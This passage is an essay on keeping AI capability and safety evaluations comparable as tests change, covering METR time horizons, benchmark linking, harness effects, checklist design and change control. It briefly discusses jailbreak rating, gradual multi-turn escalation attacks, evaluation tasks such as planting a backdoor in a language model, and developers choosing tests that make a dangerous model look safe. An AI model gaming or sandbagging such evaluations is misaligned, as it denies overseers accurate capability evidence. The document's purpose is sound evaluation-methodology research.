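| 1.5 (sound) | 2 | −2 | 1.5 |
| 1.0 (leaked) | 3.46 | −2.89 | 3.18 |
| 2.0 (broken by a software change) | 1.31 | −1.53 | 0.76 |

One leaked task out of three more than doubles the model's converted score. The leak brings the anchors closer together on the new scale, so the formula spreads all the converted scores further apart. Strong models move up and weak ones move down, which makes progress look faster than it was. The broken task is probably more dangerous, because it makes a capable model look weaker than it is. If the developer argues that the new model is safe because it scores below an old one that did no harm, this error could get the model approved for deployment.

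In this example, removing the bad anchor repairs the link completely, because the two that remain give A = 2 and B = −2 again. But a tester with three anchors has no statistical way to tell which one is bad, since a straight line can pass through any two points. Having more anchors would show which one is bad, but it doesn't help much if most of them leaked together, which could easily happen to tasks from a single published set.

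The difficulty of an anchor question can also change without a leak. NAEP used the same science question about acid rain, word for word, in 1978, 1982, 1986 and 1988. It became easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because pupils had learned more science, as Kolen recounts from Zwick's work.

The method also assumes that a single number can describe ability, so that a model which improves on one kind of task improves correspondingly on the others. The anchors must cover the range in which the scores fall, or the line will extend beyond the data that support it. The method also needs enough test-takers to estimate the difficulty of each item. NAEP has thousands of pupils, whereas an AI tester may have a dozen models, several of them closely related, and repeated runs of one model do not count as additional test-takers.

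### METR's time horizons

METR has published an unusually complete record of changing a test. Its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model would complete half the time. METR estimates it with this equation:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β is a slope. The equation has the same form as the item response model, with log h as ability and log t as difficulty, but in METR's version the slope belongs to the AI model, not the task. METR measures each task's difficulty by human working time instead of estimating it from the models' successes and failures. It can therefore add and remove tasks without anchors to fix the scale, since an hour of human work means the same in every version.

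That holds only if the human times are accurate. METR (2026) examined its own methods in March and estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Where nobody has completed a task, METR's researchers estimate the time, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length.

In January 2026 METR (2026) had moved from the first version of the test to Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human times for only 5 of the 31. It also replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with AISI's Inspect. Here are some models' horizons in minutes before and after:

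| Model | First version | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first release) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (later release) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Claude Opus 4.5's result rose from 289 to 320 minutes after the test was revised, although the model had not changed. The increase is small compared with the uncertainty, since the new figure's confidence interval runs from 170 to 729 minutes. The old interval was much wider and reached 1,268 minutes, so adding more long tasks made the measurement more precise.

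Like NAEP in 1988, METR also varied one thing at a time, running five models on the old tasks with the new software. Opus 4.5 scored 270 minutes, compared with 289 on the old software. The new software therefore appears to have lowered its score by 19 minutes and the new tasks to have raised it by 50, although chance could account for differences of that size. Among the other models, GPT-4o fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3 from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. METR found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software. A single conversion formula cannot correct for a change that raises some models' scores and lowers others'.

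The new version changed the trend more than it changed most people's picture of any one model. Estimated horizons fell for the oldest models and rose for the newest, so the trend line became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time for horizons fell from 165 days to 131, which raises yearly growth from about 4.6-fold to about 6.9-fold. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and measure a slightly different trend, but it considers the new set better and so "worth this slight change in the quantity being estimated".

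METR re-estimated scores for only 14 of the 33 models scored on the first version. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some would have needed extensive changes to their scaffold, and some had been too far behind the best models to matter. To calculate the trend since 2019, METR combined the old scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new scores for later models. The doubling time was 196 days, the same as before, but this offers limited reassurance because nobody knows what those three models would have scored on the new tasks.

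### Correcting the arithmetic

On 3 March 2026 METR changed the horizons again, without running any new tasks. Its statistical software had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every fitted curve too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. Such a correction need not damage comparability, because METR had kept the results of individual attempts and could recalculate every model's horizon in the same way. But comparing a figure from before the correction, such as the 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, with one from after it can mislead. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the correction in a dated log and still provides the results of the first version.

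The same March analysis shows how much a score can depend on the statistics once a model nears the limit of a test. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model on METR's chart at the time, had a horizon of about 12 hours. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell to 9 hours, even though its record was now strictly better. In the real data, Opus 4.6 occasionally failed at very easy tasks, and the fitted curve had to be shallow to accommodate those failures. A shallow curve also falls slowly for long tasks, and METR has no tasks over 30 hours long to constrain it there. Without the easy failures, the curve could be steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

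METR checked for leaks by comparing public tasks with private ones. About 15% of its tasks are public. When it left them out, most models' time horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. A leak would produce this pattern, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. The difference came almost entirely from a handful of optimisation tasks, and Opus 4.6 also does well on such tasks elsewhere. METR suspects that the gap mostly reflects how few tasks determine the result. The comparison can raise suspicion of a leak, but statistics alone could not have distinguished a leak from real ability.

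Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that there were so few hard tasks that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR has since labelled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

An independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found the growth rate more robust than the horizons themselves. It varied how METR treats human completion times, for instance by counting the people who tried a task and failed, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The result covers how tasks are timed but not which tasks are chosen, and a change of tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 had already shortened the doubling time by a fifth. An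 error that affects every model equally hardly matters for forecasting progress, but it matters a great deal to a developer whose capability threshold is a fixed number of hours.

### Joining many benchmarks

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index compares models that have been tested on different benchmarks. It uses an equation of the same form, with a whole benchmark in place of a single task. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and on how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from a table of scores in which many cells are empty.

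Models tested on several benchmarks serve as anchors. GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-6 Astra, from 2026, are hard to compare directly, because Astra nearly completes any benchmark that GPT-4 can make progress on. But GPT-4 shares benchmarks with slightly later models, those share harder ones with later models still, and so on up to Astra. Epoch's tables put GPT-4 at 125.8 and Astra at 167. A long chain accumulates error at each link, and it relies heavily on the assumption that one number can describe ability.

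The index remains usable when a benchmark saturates, because newer benchmarks cover the top of the scale. Old scores can move slightly when Epoch refits the equation to new data. OpenAI's o1, for example, scored 142.3 in one edition of Epoch's tables and 142.7 in a later one. A more serious limitation for safety work is that the index averages over many skills, so a model could become much better at helping with a biological weapon without any visible change in its score.

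People have also tried to convert the index into time horizons. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes a rule of thumb, based on the models that have both scores, that five points on the index correspond to a doubling of METR's horizon at 80% success. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. METR's data for the 80% horizon reach about 4 hours, so this estimate extends the conversion about three doublings beyond the range where anyone could check it.

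Naam compared such estimates with data that OpenAI and Google had published about tasks inside the companies. The converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the discrepancy arises because METR's human times come from people who are new to a task, and an expert in the area might be as much as ten times faster. Even dividing by ten would leave the estimates three or four times too long. Naam also had to adjust OpenAI's figure for impossible or ambiguous tasks, so the exact multiple is uncertain. His comparison casts more doubt on whether time horizons measure real work than on the link between the two scales, which may be sound within the range where both have data.

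### Corrected tasks and different harnesses

In June 2026, Epoch published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a corrected version of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, its set of hard mathematics problems. The corrected tier has 43 problems, down from 50. The update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The best model scored about 5% on the original tier when it was new, in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected tier in September 2026.

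Subtracting one percentage from the other would be wrong because they come from different sets of problems, but a rough bound on the effect of the faults is still possible. If 42% of the original tier was faulty and the 2025 model lost a mark on every faulty problem, its score should have been about 47%, less than half of Astra's. The 42% covers all tiers and may not be right for the hardest one, but faults would have to be far more common there to explain most of the rise. The same faults could easily reverse the order of two models whose scores are a few points apart. To compare such models, Epoch would have to run both on the corrected set or re-mark their stored answers to problems whose wording had not changed.

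Scores can differ by more than this even when the tasks are identical. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The difference came from the harness, or scaffold, around the model. The lower score came from the foundation's Standard harness, which it uses for every developer's models. The higher one came from its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features designed by OpenAI to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task.

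The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure to compare with the 30.16% that Claude Opus 5 had scored in July. Comparing 30.16% with 99.9% would combine the effects of a new model and a new harness. The foundation also cannot use Astra's two scores to convert other models' results between the harnesses, because another company's model might gain much less from features that OpenAI designed. METR had seen the same thing on a smaller scale when it changed its software.

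A developer that wants to rule out a dangerous ability should look at the highest score anyone can get from the model, rather than the like-for-like score, because an attacker can use the best harness available. If the puzzles had been hacking tasks, the Standard harness would have given a fairer ranking but badly understated the danger. Reporting both scores takes little work beyond the additional runs, and lets readers compare models and judge the danger.

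### When the scale moves and nobody edits the test

Some scores are relative to a baseline outside the test. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of a framework for rating jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's guardrails. The framework scores a jailbreak by what it adds to what is already available. This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, because closing one route to help that people can already get elsewhere achieves little.

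It also means that a rating can change while the jailbreak, the model and the framework all stay the same. Suppose a jailbreak gets a high rating because it extracts help that no other source offers. Six months later, another developer releases a model that gives the same help to anyone who asks, and a new assessment of the same jailbreak produces a low rating. Falling ratings could therefore mean that guardrails had improved, or that dangerous help had become easier to find elsewhere. To tell these apart, assessors would need to record what help they believed was available at the time, so that someone could later rate an old jailbreak against the new baseline or a new one against the old.

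Human uplift trials have the same weakness when the comparison group uses web search. As search engines add AI answers, that group improves, so a model of constant ability will show less uplift each year. The result may correctly measure what the model adds, but it is a poor measure of the total help available to an attacker, which could be rising.

### Tests that have no past

All of these methods assume that the old and new versions measure the same thing, or nearly so, but a test for a new threat model usually measures something different. For example, a developer might replace single harmful prompts with long conversations in which the user escalates gradually. Two models that refused the same share of single prompts could behave very differently by the tenth message, and their old scores wouldn't show which would do better. Anchors wouldn't solve this, because any single prompts kept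 in the new test would link only the single-prompt parts of the two tests.

METR's latest tasks raise the same difficulty. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published new evaluations of abilities that could speed up AI research. These included longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. Models that do well at coding still fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments. No one could have predicted these results from a time horizon on coding tasks, so it would be a mistake to treat them as more points on the same curve. The evaluation-design task also can't yet be used to rank models by how many useful designs they produce,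 because they all score zero.

Testers can sometimes run old models on a new test, which lets them compare old and new models without converting the old scores. This works only while the old models are still available and testers can get them to run, which was no longer true of some of the models that METR left out of Time Horizon 1.1. Developers could help by keeping models accessible to evaluators after withdrawing them from sale.

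If no old model is available, the record begins with the first model to take the test. Its developer cannot argue that the model scores lower on the new danger than one already in use, because no earlier model has a score. The developer must instead argue from a skill the model lacks or from the results of a simulated attack.

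## How should a checklist be designed so that it can be revised?

A developer that has no earlier score to compare with must argue from several kinds of evidence, and a checklist helps its staff remember them all. Pilots and surgeons relied on checklists long before AI testers did. Some ticked the items without doing the work, and others followed a list in situations it was not designed for.

### A list written for another emergency

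Pilots use normal checklists to confirm routine settings, for instance before take-off, and emergency checklists when something breaks. Degani and Wiener (1990), in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, studied the normal kind for NASA, after American accident investigators asked whether some way of presenting a checklist would improve pilots' performance. According to AIN's *Best Practices in Checklist Design Account for Human Limitations* (2023), the researchers found faults in the physical design of the lists and social reasons why pilots misused or skipped them. They looked at airline mergers and pressure to keep to schedule, problems that rewording an item would not fix. One of their guidelines was that pilots should answer with the actual setting, such as the flap angle, instead of "set" or "checked". Likewise, a reader learns much more from an AI tester who writes "ten attempts,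 100 million tokens each" than from one who writes "adequate attempts".

A well-known failure of an emergency checklist came on 15 January 2009, when US Airways flight 1549 hit a flock of birds near New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The aircraft had climbed to only about 3,060 feet. According to FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the first officer began the first part of a three-part checklist for the failure of both engines. The checklist was designed for a failure at cruising altitude, where a crew has time, and enough height to dive and gain the speed needed for a restart. Both pilots realised that they could not reach that speed by diving. The captain landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

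The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report (NTSB, 2010) named the design of emergency checklists as a safety issue. The board concluded that the crew had picked the most applicable checklist in their handbook, although it did not fully apply, and that they would have been more likely to finish one written for low altitude. The captain improved the outcome by starting the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity, before the first officer had opened the handbook.

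The checklist's fault lay in an assumption about altitude that applied to the whole list, so a reviewer who checked it item by item might have found nothing wrong. The NTSB therefore recommended guidelines covering the order of critical items, the length of a list, and the time and mental effort it takes. It also wanted designers to consider "opt outs or gates", points where a crew can leave a list that does not fit their situation.

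### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals and in Ontario

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items. The operating team goes through them aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) compared patients at eight hospitals in eight countries before and after the checklist was introduced. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) made the same kind of comparison after nearly every hospital in the province had adopted a checklist, using the three months before and after each hospital did so.

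| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Before | 3,733 patients | 109,341 operations |
| After | 3,955 patients | 106,370 operations |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |

Neither fall in Ontario was statistically significant, but the study was large enough to detect an effect like the earlier one. Its 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, which excludes anything close to the near-halving in the eight hospitals.

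Lucian Leape, a surgeon who studied patient safety, argued in an editorial published with the Ontario results that staff had probably not really used the checklist. Ontario's hospitals had to report their compliance publicly, and they claimed to use the checklist in almost every operation, but ticking the boxes did not prove that staff had stopped to talk. The eight hospitals, by contrast, had local teams to introduce the checklist and train staff. They also had more room to improve. In the four hospitals in high-income countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Without a control group, Haynes and colleagues could not rule out that something else had improved at the same time, or that staff took more care because researchers were watching. Leape's explanation seems to me the most plausible for much of the gap, but neither study can show whether it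 is right.

A count of ticked boxes cannot show whether a new version has changed what people do. Both studies measured the effect of a whole list, so neither can show which of the 19 items matter, and a hospital that wants to shorten the list has little evidence about what it can safely drop. The WHO nevertheless invites changes. In a note printed on the checklist, it says the list is not comprehensive and encourages hospitals to adapt it to local practice. In the accompanying manual, it warns them not to delete a safety step merely because they find it hard to carry out.

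### Anthropic's placeholder tasks

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, in force from 19 September 2023, contained a requirement that was hard to revise because it named particular tests. Anthropic promised stronger protections for any model that showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own, "as defined by 50% aggregate success rate on the tasks listed" in an appendix. The five tasks, each supposed to take a human expert two to eight hours, included writing a simple worm, planting a backdoor in a small language model, and adding a feature to web software.

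Anthropic called the tasks examples and placeholders, expected them to change substantially, and told evaluators to replace any that a model had memorised. One task involved imitating Anthropic's own programming interface, and Anthropic warned that the task would need modifying if the interface changed dramatically. But in the same document, Anthropic gave a slight change to the set of evaluations as an example of a policy update, which needed the board's approval and had to appear in the document before it took effect. On a strict reading, evaluators needed the board's approval even to adapt a task to a changed interface.

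The evaluators changed the tasks without a policy update. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed this among a few instances where it had fallen short of the policy's "full letter". It added that the policy was ambiguous and that the new tests better measured what a model could do on tasks of two to eight hours. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the new tests were better, but if they were, the evaluators had to choose between using them and following the safer reading of the rules.

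The pass mark was ambiguous too. A 50% aggregate success rate most naturally means that half of all attempts succeed, which would be 25 out of 50 if a model tried each of the five tasks ten times. According to the appendix, a model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks, so three successes in 50 attempts could be enough. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a think-tank paper, quotes Anthropic's model card for Claude 3, which used the appendix's rule. That rule was the more cautious choice, but when a checklist states a rule in two places, the two versions can conflict, especially if someone edits only one of them.

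A better clause would separate the requirement from the tasks, which belong to different layers of an evaluation and need to change at different speeds. It could look like this:

| Part | Wording | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A model reaches the threshold if it passes at least half of a varied set of tasks that test the skills it would need to obtain resources and survive without human help. Each task takes an expert two to eight hours. | The board |
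| Pass rule | A model passes a task if it succeeds at least once in ten attempts. | The board |
| Tasks | The evaluation team keeps the current tasks in a register, with measured human times. | The evaluation team |
| Replacement | Before testing a new model, the team records why it replaced a task and runs an earlier model on both the old task and the new one. | The board |

Under this clause, the evaluators of 2024 could have used their improved tasks without departing from the policy, but they could not have used tasks that take an expert 20 minutes, or decided after seeing the results that a model must succeed five times in ten. Running an earlier model on both versions of the tasks would also have let them compare the new results with the old ones.

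Anthropic's own 2024 rewrite of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* went further. It kept the two-to-eight-hour range but named no tasks and set no pass mark. The only criterion was whether a model could do "a wide range" of such work. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance, and that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too strict. Reaching the old threshold had also automatically triggered a requirement for stronger protections, whereas reaching the new "checkpoint" led to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic had concluded that the abilities in question did not justify the stronger protections. That may be right, but it is a separate decision from letting evaluators update their tasks, and readers can judge the two changes more easily if a developer makes them separately.

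### Reasons, owners and dates

The tasks were labelled "placeholder", so readers knew they were temporary, but the appendix gave no replacement date, and they stayed in the policy for almost 13 months. If the appendix had set a review date before the next round of testing, someone would have had to renew, replace or delete the tasks while there was still time to amend the policy. A review date only works if a named person has to act on it. Anthropic's 2024 version made the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, responsible for interpreting unclear passages, and required the company to reapprove its stronger safeguards at least once a year.

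Each item also needs a written reason, including the assumptions it depends on. If the engine checklist had included the note "assumes enough height to reach restart speed" beside the restart steps, a reviewer could have asked what a crew should do without that height. A reason also helps people decide when to delete an item. In the notes on removing the old replication threshold, Anthropic described it as an attempt to have some trigger in place while it learned more about the threats. If that explanation had appeared beside the threshold from the start, outsiders would have known how firmly to rely on it.

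All this adds paperwork, and people can end up updating a review date without reconsidering the item. For a long list, it may be enough to give each group of items one review date and to keep individual dates for items that depend on the state of technology, such as a token budget or the name of a particular model.

### A short core, with modules

People have long disagreed about how short a checklist should be. Flight Safety Foundation (1991) described two approaches to shortened cockpit lists. Under the engineering approach, a list meant to verify that an aircraft is correctly set up should include every item, while under the psychological approach it should allow for the limits of the people who use it. AI testers have weeks rather than minutes, so they can manage more items than a pilot in an emergency, but a release date can put them under pressure too.

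Dividing the checklist into modules avoids part of this conflict. A short core covers what every evaluation needs, and each threat or method has its own list. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* offers a reasonable start for the core: the purpose of the evaluation, the context of use it is meant to inform, and the metrics, datasets and protocols. After flight 1549, the NTSB recommended a separate checklist and procedure for losing both engines at low altitude, which is in effect a module.

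Public institutes have begun to divide their guidance in this way. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) leaves problems specific to testing agents, such as the design of scaffolds and sandboxes, to other publications, including an example protocol from METR. METR can revise its protocol without anyone having to revise the general guidance.

For a developer, the main benefit of a modular checklist is that one change need not affect every result. When testers learn that attackers escalate gradually over many messages, they can rewrite the module on misuse in conversation and leave the hacking module alone, so hacking scores stay comparable across versions. However, somebody has to be responsible for threats that span modules, because these can otherwise go untested. If one team tests biology and another tests hacking, neither may test whether a model could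 break into a laboratory's computers to obtain a dangerous design.

### Asking what the list leaves out

An opening question can identify some cases that a checklist doesn't fit. The checklist used on flight 1549 could have started with an altitude check that sent low-flying crews to a shorter list. An AI evaluation could likewise start with a question about whether the model has abilities that the procedure was not written for, such as using new tools or working with copies of itself.

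Published guidance can also list what it leaves out. Australia's version of the guidance, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, lists red-teaming, agentic evaluations and human uplift studies among its exclusions. A tester who follows every step therefore knows that these remain to be done.

These exclusions cover methods that people already know about. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic also tried to address unknown threats by requiring "a compelling case" that no untested threat model carried substantial risk. Nobody can prove such a negative, so evaluators are likely to respond with a paragraph of reassurance. A more useful item would be "What is the most serious threat that these tests do not cover, and why is it acceptable to go ahead?" An evaluator who had only single-prompt tests could have answered that they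 did not cover long conversations, and a reviewer could then have disagreed that it was acceptable to go ahead. Evaluators cannot name a threat that nobody has imagined, so the question works better if people outside the evaluation team answer it too.

Revisions tend to make a checklist longer, so its owners need an equally regular way to remove items. The surgical studies show that removal is difficult because an item that has caught nothing for two years may be useless, or it may be the reason that nothing went wrong. AI testers can often find out more easily than hospitals can, by planting a fault, such as a broken tool or a grader that marks correct answers wrong, and seeing whether the item catches it. If another item always catches the same fault, the owners can remove one of them.

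### STREAM, a checklist for reporting

The most developed checklist for dangerous-capability evaluations covers how developers report them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what a developer should disclose about its chemical and biological benchmarks in a model report, the document that accompanies a new model. They started from an earlier checklist by one of them, Luca Righetti, and consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Version 1 has 28 criteria in six groups:

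| Group | Criteria | Example of what a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | How the developer checked the marking |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which safeguards were active during the test |
| Model performance | 3 | The number of runs and the uncertainty |
| Baseline | 5 | How well human experts did, and who they were |
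| Interpretation | 5 | Any notable disagreement about what the results mean |

A report gets half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting the criterion in full. For the criterion on ruling out an ability, the minimum is to state whether a score could be strong evidence for or against the ability. Full credit requires the score ranges, the reason for them, and whether the developer set them before or after running the test. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice test on laboratory troubleshooting where novices score 60%. A model that scores below 60% very probably lacks expert skill, while a higher score would call for more testing.

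STREAM follows several of the principles above. It specifies what a developer must disclose but leaves the choice of test open, and each criterion has a written justification. McCaslin and colleagues removed components whose value to outside readers was unclear. They also replaced vague prompts with specific ones. Instead of describing "how the test was developed", a developer must describe the question-writers' experience and state whether anyone independently reviewed the answers. Five people used a draft to score two model reports, and the drafters reworded it in response.

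STREAM assesses only whether a report gives readers enough information to notice flaws in the evaluations, so a report on badly flawed evaluations can still score full marks. Version 1 does not fully cover red-teaming or uplift studies, and none of its 28 headline questions is about which threats the developer did not test.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The checklist has 23 criteria if each pair of alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, is counted once. For 16 of these, at least one evaluation across the three reports met at least the minimum, and for eight, at least one met the criterion fully. Individual evaluations met fewer criteria. OpenAI's best evaluation met 11 of 20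 applicable criteria at least partly, Anthropic's best met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's best met 5 of 19.

No report met the other seven criteria. None included an example question, full details of how the testers elicited the model's abilities, or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Developers may have omitted some of this information for security or commercial reasons. STREAM allows for this by accepting a statement from an independent party that has seen the details.

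The missing information could matter a great deal. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest, though the humans had taken a harder version of one of these. OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores for the virology test that all three companies used in some form, but they left out the confidence intervals that Google DeepMind provided.

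The comparison does not show how well the three developers follow STREAM, because they published their reports before it existed. The comparison's three authors had helped to write STREAM and found some subjective judgement unavoidable even with a detailed rubric, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. They wanted, among other things, to learn which criteria developers find hard to meet, so that later versions can take this into account. A new version would be fairly easy to link to the old one, because a model report stays the same after its model is no longer available, and scorers can apply the new criteria to old reports at any time.

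### When the developer chooses the test

Open wording lets a developer choose tests that give the answer it wants. If the tests are too hard, a dangerous model fails them and looks safe, and if they are too easy, a new model gets the same score as its predecessor and looks no more dangerous.

The virology test shows how the second error can happen without bad faith. OpenAI's report on o3 used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to identify every correct answer. Reed and colleagues report that o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version had probably saturated and hidden a real improvement. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and SecureBio recommended the harder version only after the o3 report came out.

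Naming the test in OpenAI's policy would not have helped here. If the policy had specified the single-answer version, OpenAI's evaluators would have had to keep using it after a better one appeared. Precise wording also doesn't bind a developer that can rewrite it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Anthropic for loosening a security requirement shortly before releasing the first model that had to meet it, and argues that developers should justify such changes with risk modelling before they develop the model. There is a wider dispute about whether developers should bind themselves more tightly, but naming tasks in a policy is a poor way to do it.

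A better protection is to let evaluators choose, provided they disclose the choice and someone else reviews it. The timing of the disclosure matters most, because evaluators who register their tasks and score ranges before the first run cannot pick whichever test turned out best. The reviewer also has to examine the substance of the choice. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures. Such a reviewer could confirm that a capability report existed without checking whether the tasks in it were hard enough.

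Anthropic has since given reviewers a larger role. From April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, could request outside reviews of its risk reports and had to approve the reviewers. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate provisions on how reviewers are selected, what they can see and when, and what their reviews should contain. METR, an outside reviewer, found that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold for automated research, which shows that reviewers can challenge a developer's judgement as well as its paperwork.

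Reviewers can only do this if they receive the details that all three 2025 model reports left out, above all how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed. They also need these details before release. A reviewer who first sees the task list after release can improve the next evaluation, but the model is already in use.

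## How is a change proposed, approved and recorded?

An outside reviewer who gets the task list before release also needs to know which version of the test produced each score, what has changed since the previous version, and who approved the change. Change control produces this record. It requires that nobody alter a product or procedure until someone else has considered the likely effects and approved the change. Engineers, drug manufacturers and IT departments use some form of it.

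In 1974, staff at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, removed a damaged reactor from a chain of six and bridged the gap with an improvised pipe, without properly assessing the risk. The pipe gave way, and the explosion killed 28 people. American safety regulations now require such plants to have people from several disciplines review a proposed change. A badly planned change to an AI test can make a dangerous model look safe.

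### From request to archive

Suppose an engineer wants to raise the allowance in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. She first writes a request describing the change and the reason for it. Colleagues then assess the effects. Scores will probably rise, and each attempt could cost up to ten times as much. They should also check what depends on the score. If a safety framework requires stronger safeguards once a model solves 40% of the tasks, the larger allowance will make models reach that threshold sooner, even though nobody has edited the framework.

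Someone other than the engineer has to approve her request, because she has put work into the change and wants to see it used. If she works for the developer, she may also want the model released on time. IT departments often approve a significant change twice, once before staff build it and again after they test it. This would suit evaluations, because the approver could set the conditions for success before anyone sees the new scores.

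In the trial, the same models take both versions, which also lets testers link the two scales if there are enough models.

After a successful trial, the approver sets an effective date, such as 1 March. The new version should apply to every model whose testing begins on or after that date, so that a developer can't see both results and then choose the more flattering one. During a transition period, testers run both versions and report both scores. The old version is then archived with its prompts, grader, software and the models' raw answers. Keeping the raw answers lets testers re-mark them if they later find a fault in the grader.

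Sometimes a run can't follow a sound procedure, for instance because the model doesn't accept the usual tool format. Engineers use the term "deviation" for written permission to depart from a requirement in such a case. A deviation doesn't change the procedure or its version number, but testers should report it next to the score.

### Routine, ordinary and emergency changes

Few teams would follow all these steps to correct a spelling mistake. ServiceNow's *Change types* (2026) describes the three types of change in ITIL, a widely used set of practices for managing IT. A standard change is common and low-risk and follows a fixed procedure, so staff can make it without approval each time. A normal change goes through the whole process, while an emergency change is too urgent to wait for it.

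At Stanford University IT, a change becomes standard only after staff have taken it through the normal process at least three to five times without problems. Evaluators could treat replacing leaked tasks the same way. The first few times, they would run older models on both the old and new tasks and have someone outside the team check the results. After that, the team could replace tasks using the same method without outside approval.

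Stanford's examples of emergencies include a service outage and a critical security flaw. Staff record emergency changes, and reviewers approve them afterwards. An equivalent emergency in an evaluation might be discovering mid-run that an agent can reach the real internet. Any engineer should be able to stop the run immediately.

Most problems found shortly before a release are less extreme and only need a faster decision. Boston University's *Engineering IT Change Management* has an "urgent" class for changes that can't wait for the usual notice period but still need approval from a manager or an emergency board. A faulty grader discovered two days before a launch belongs in this class. If emergency rules covered such fixes, a developer could also use them to drop an inconvenient test and ask for approval after releasing the model.

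### What a version number should tell the reader

Software developers often use three-part version numbers such as 2.3.1, following a convention called semantic versioning. SemVer's *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0* requires developers to first declare the software's public interface, the part that other programs rely on. The first number, "major", goes up when a change breaks compatibility with that interface. The second, "minor", goes up when the developer adds something compatible, and the third, "patch", goes up when a bug fix doesn't affect the interface.

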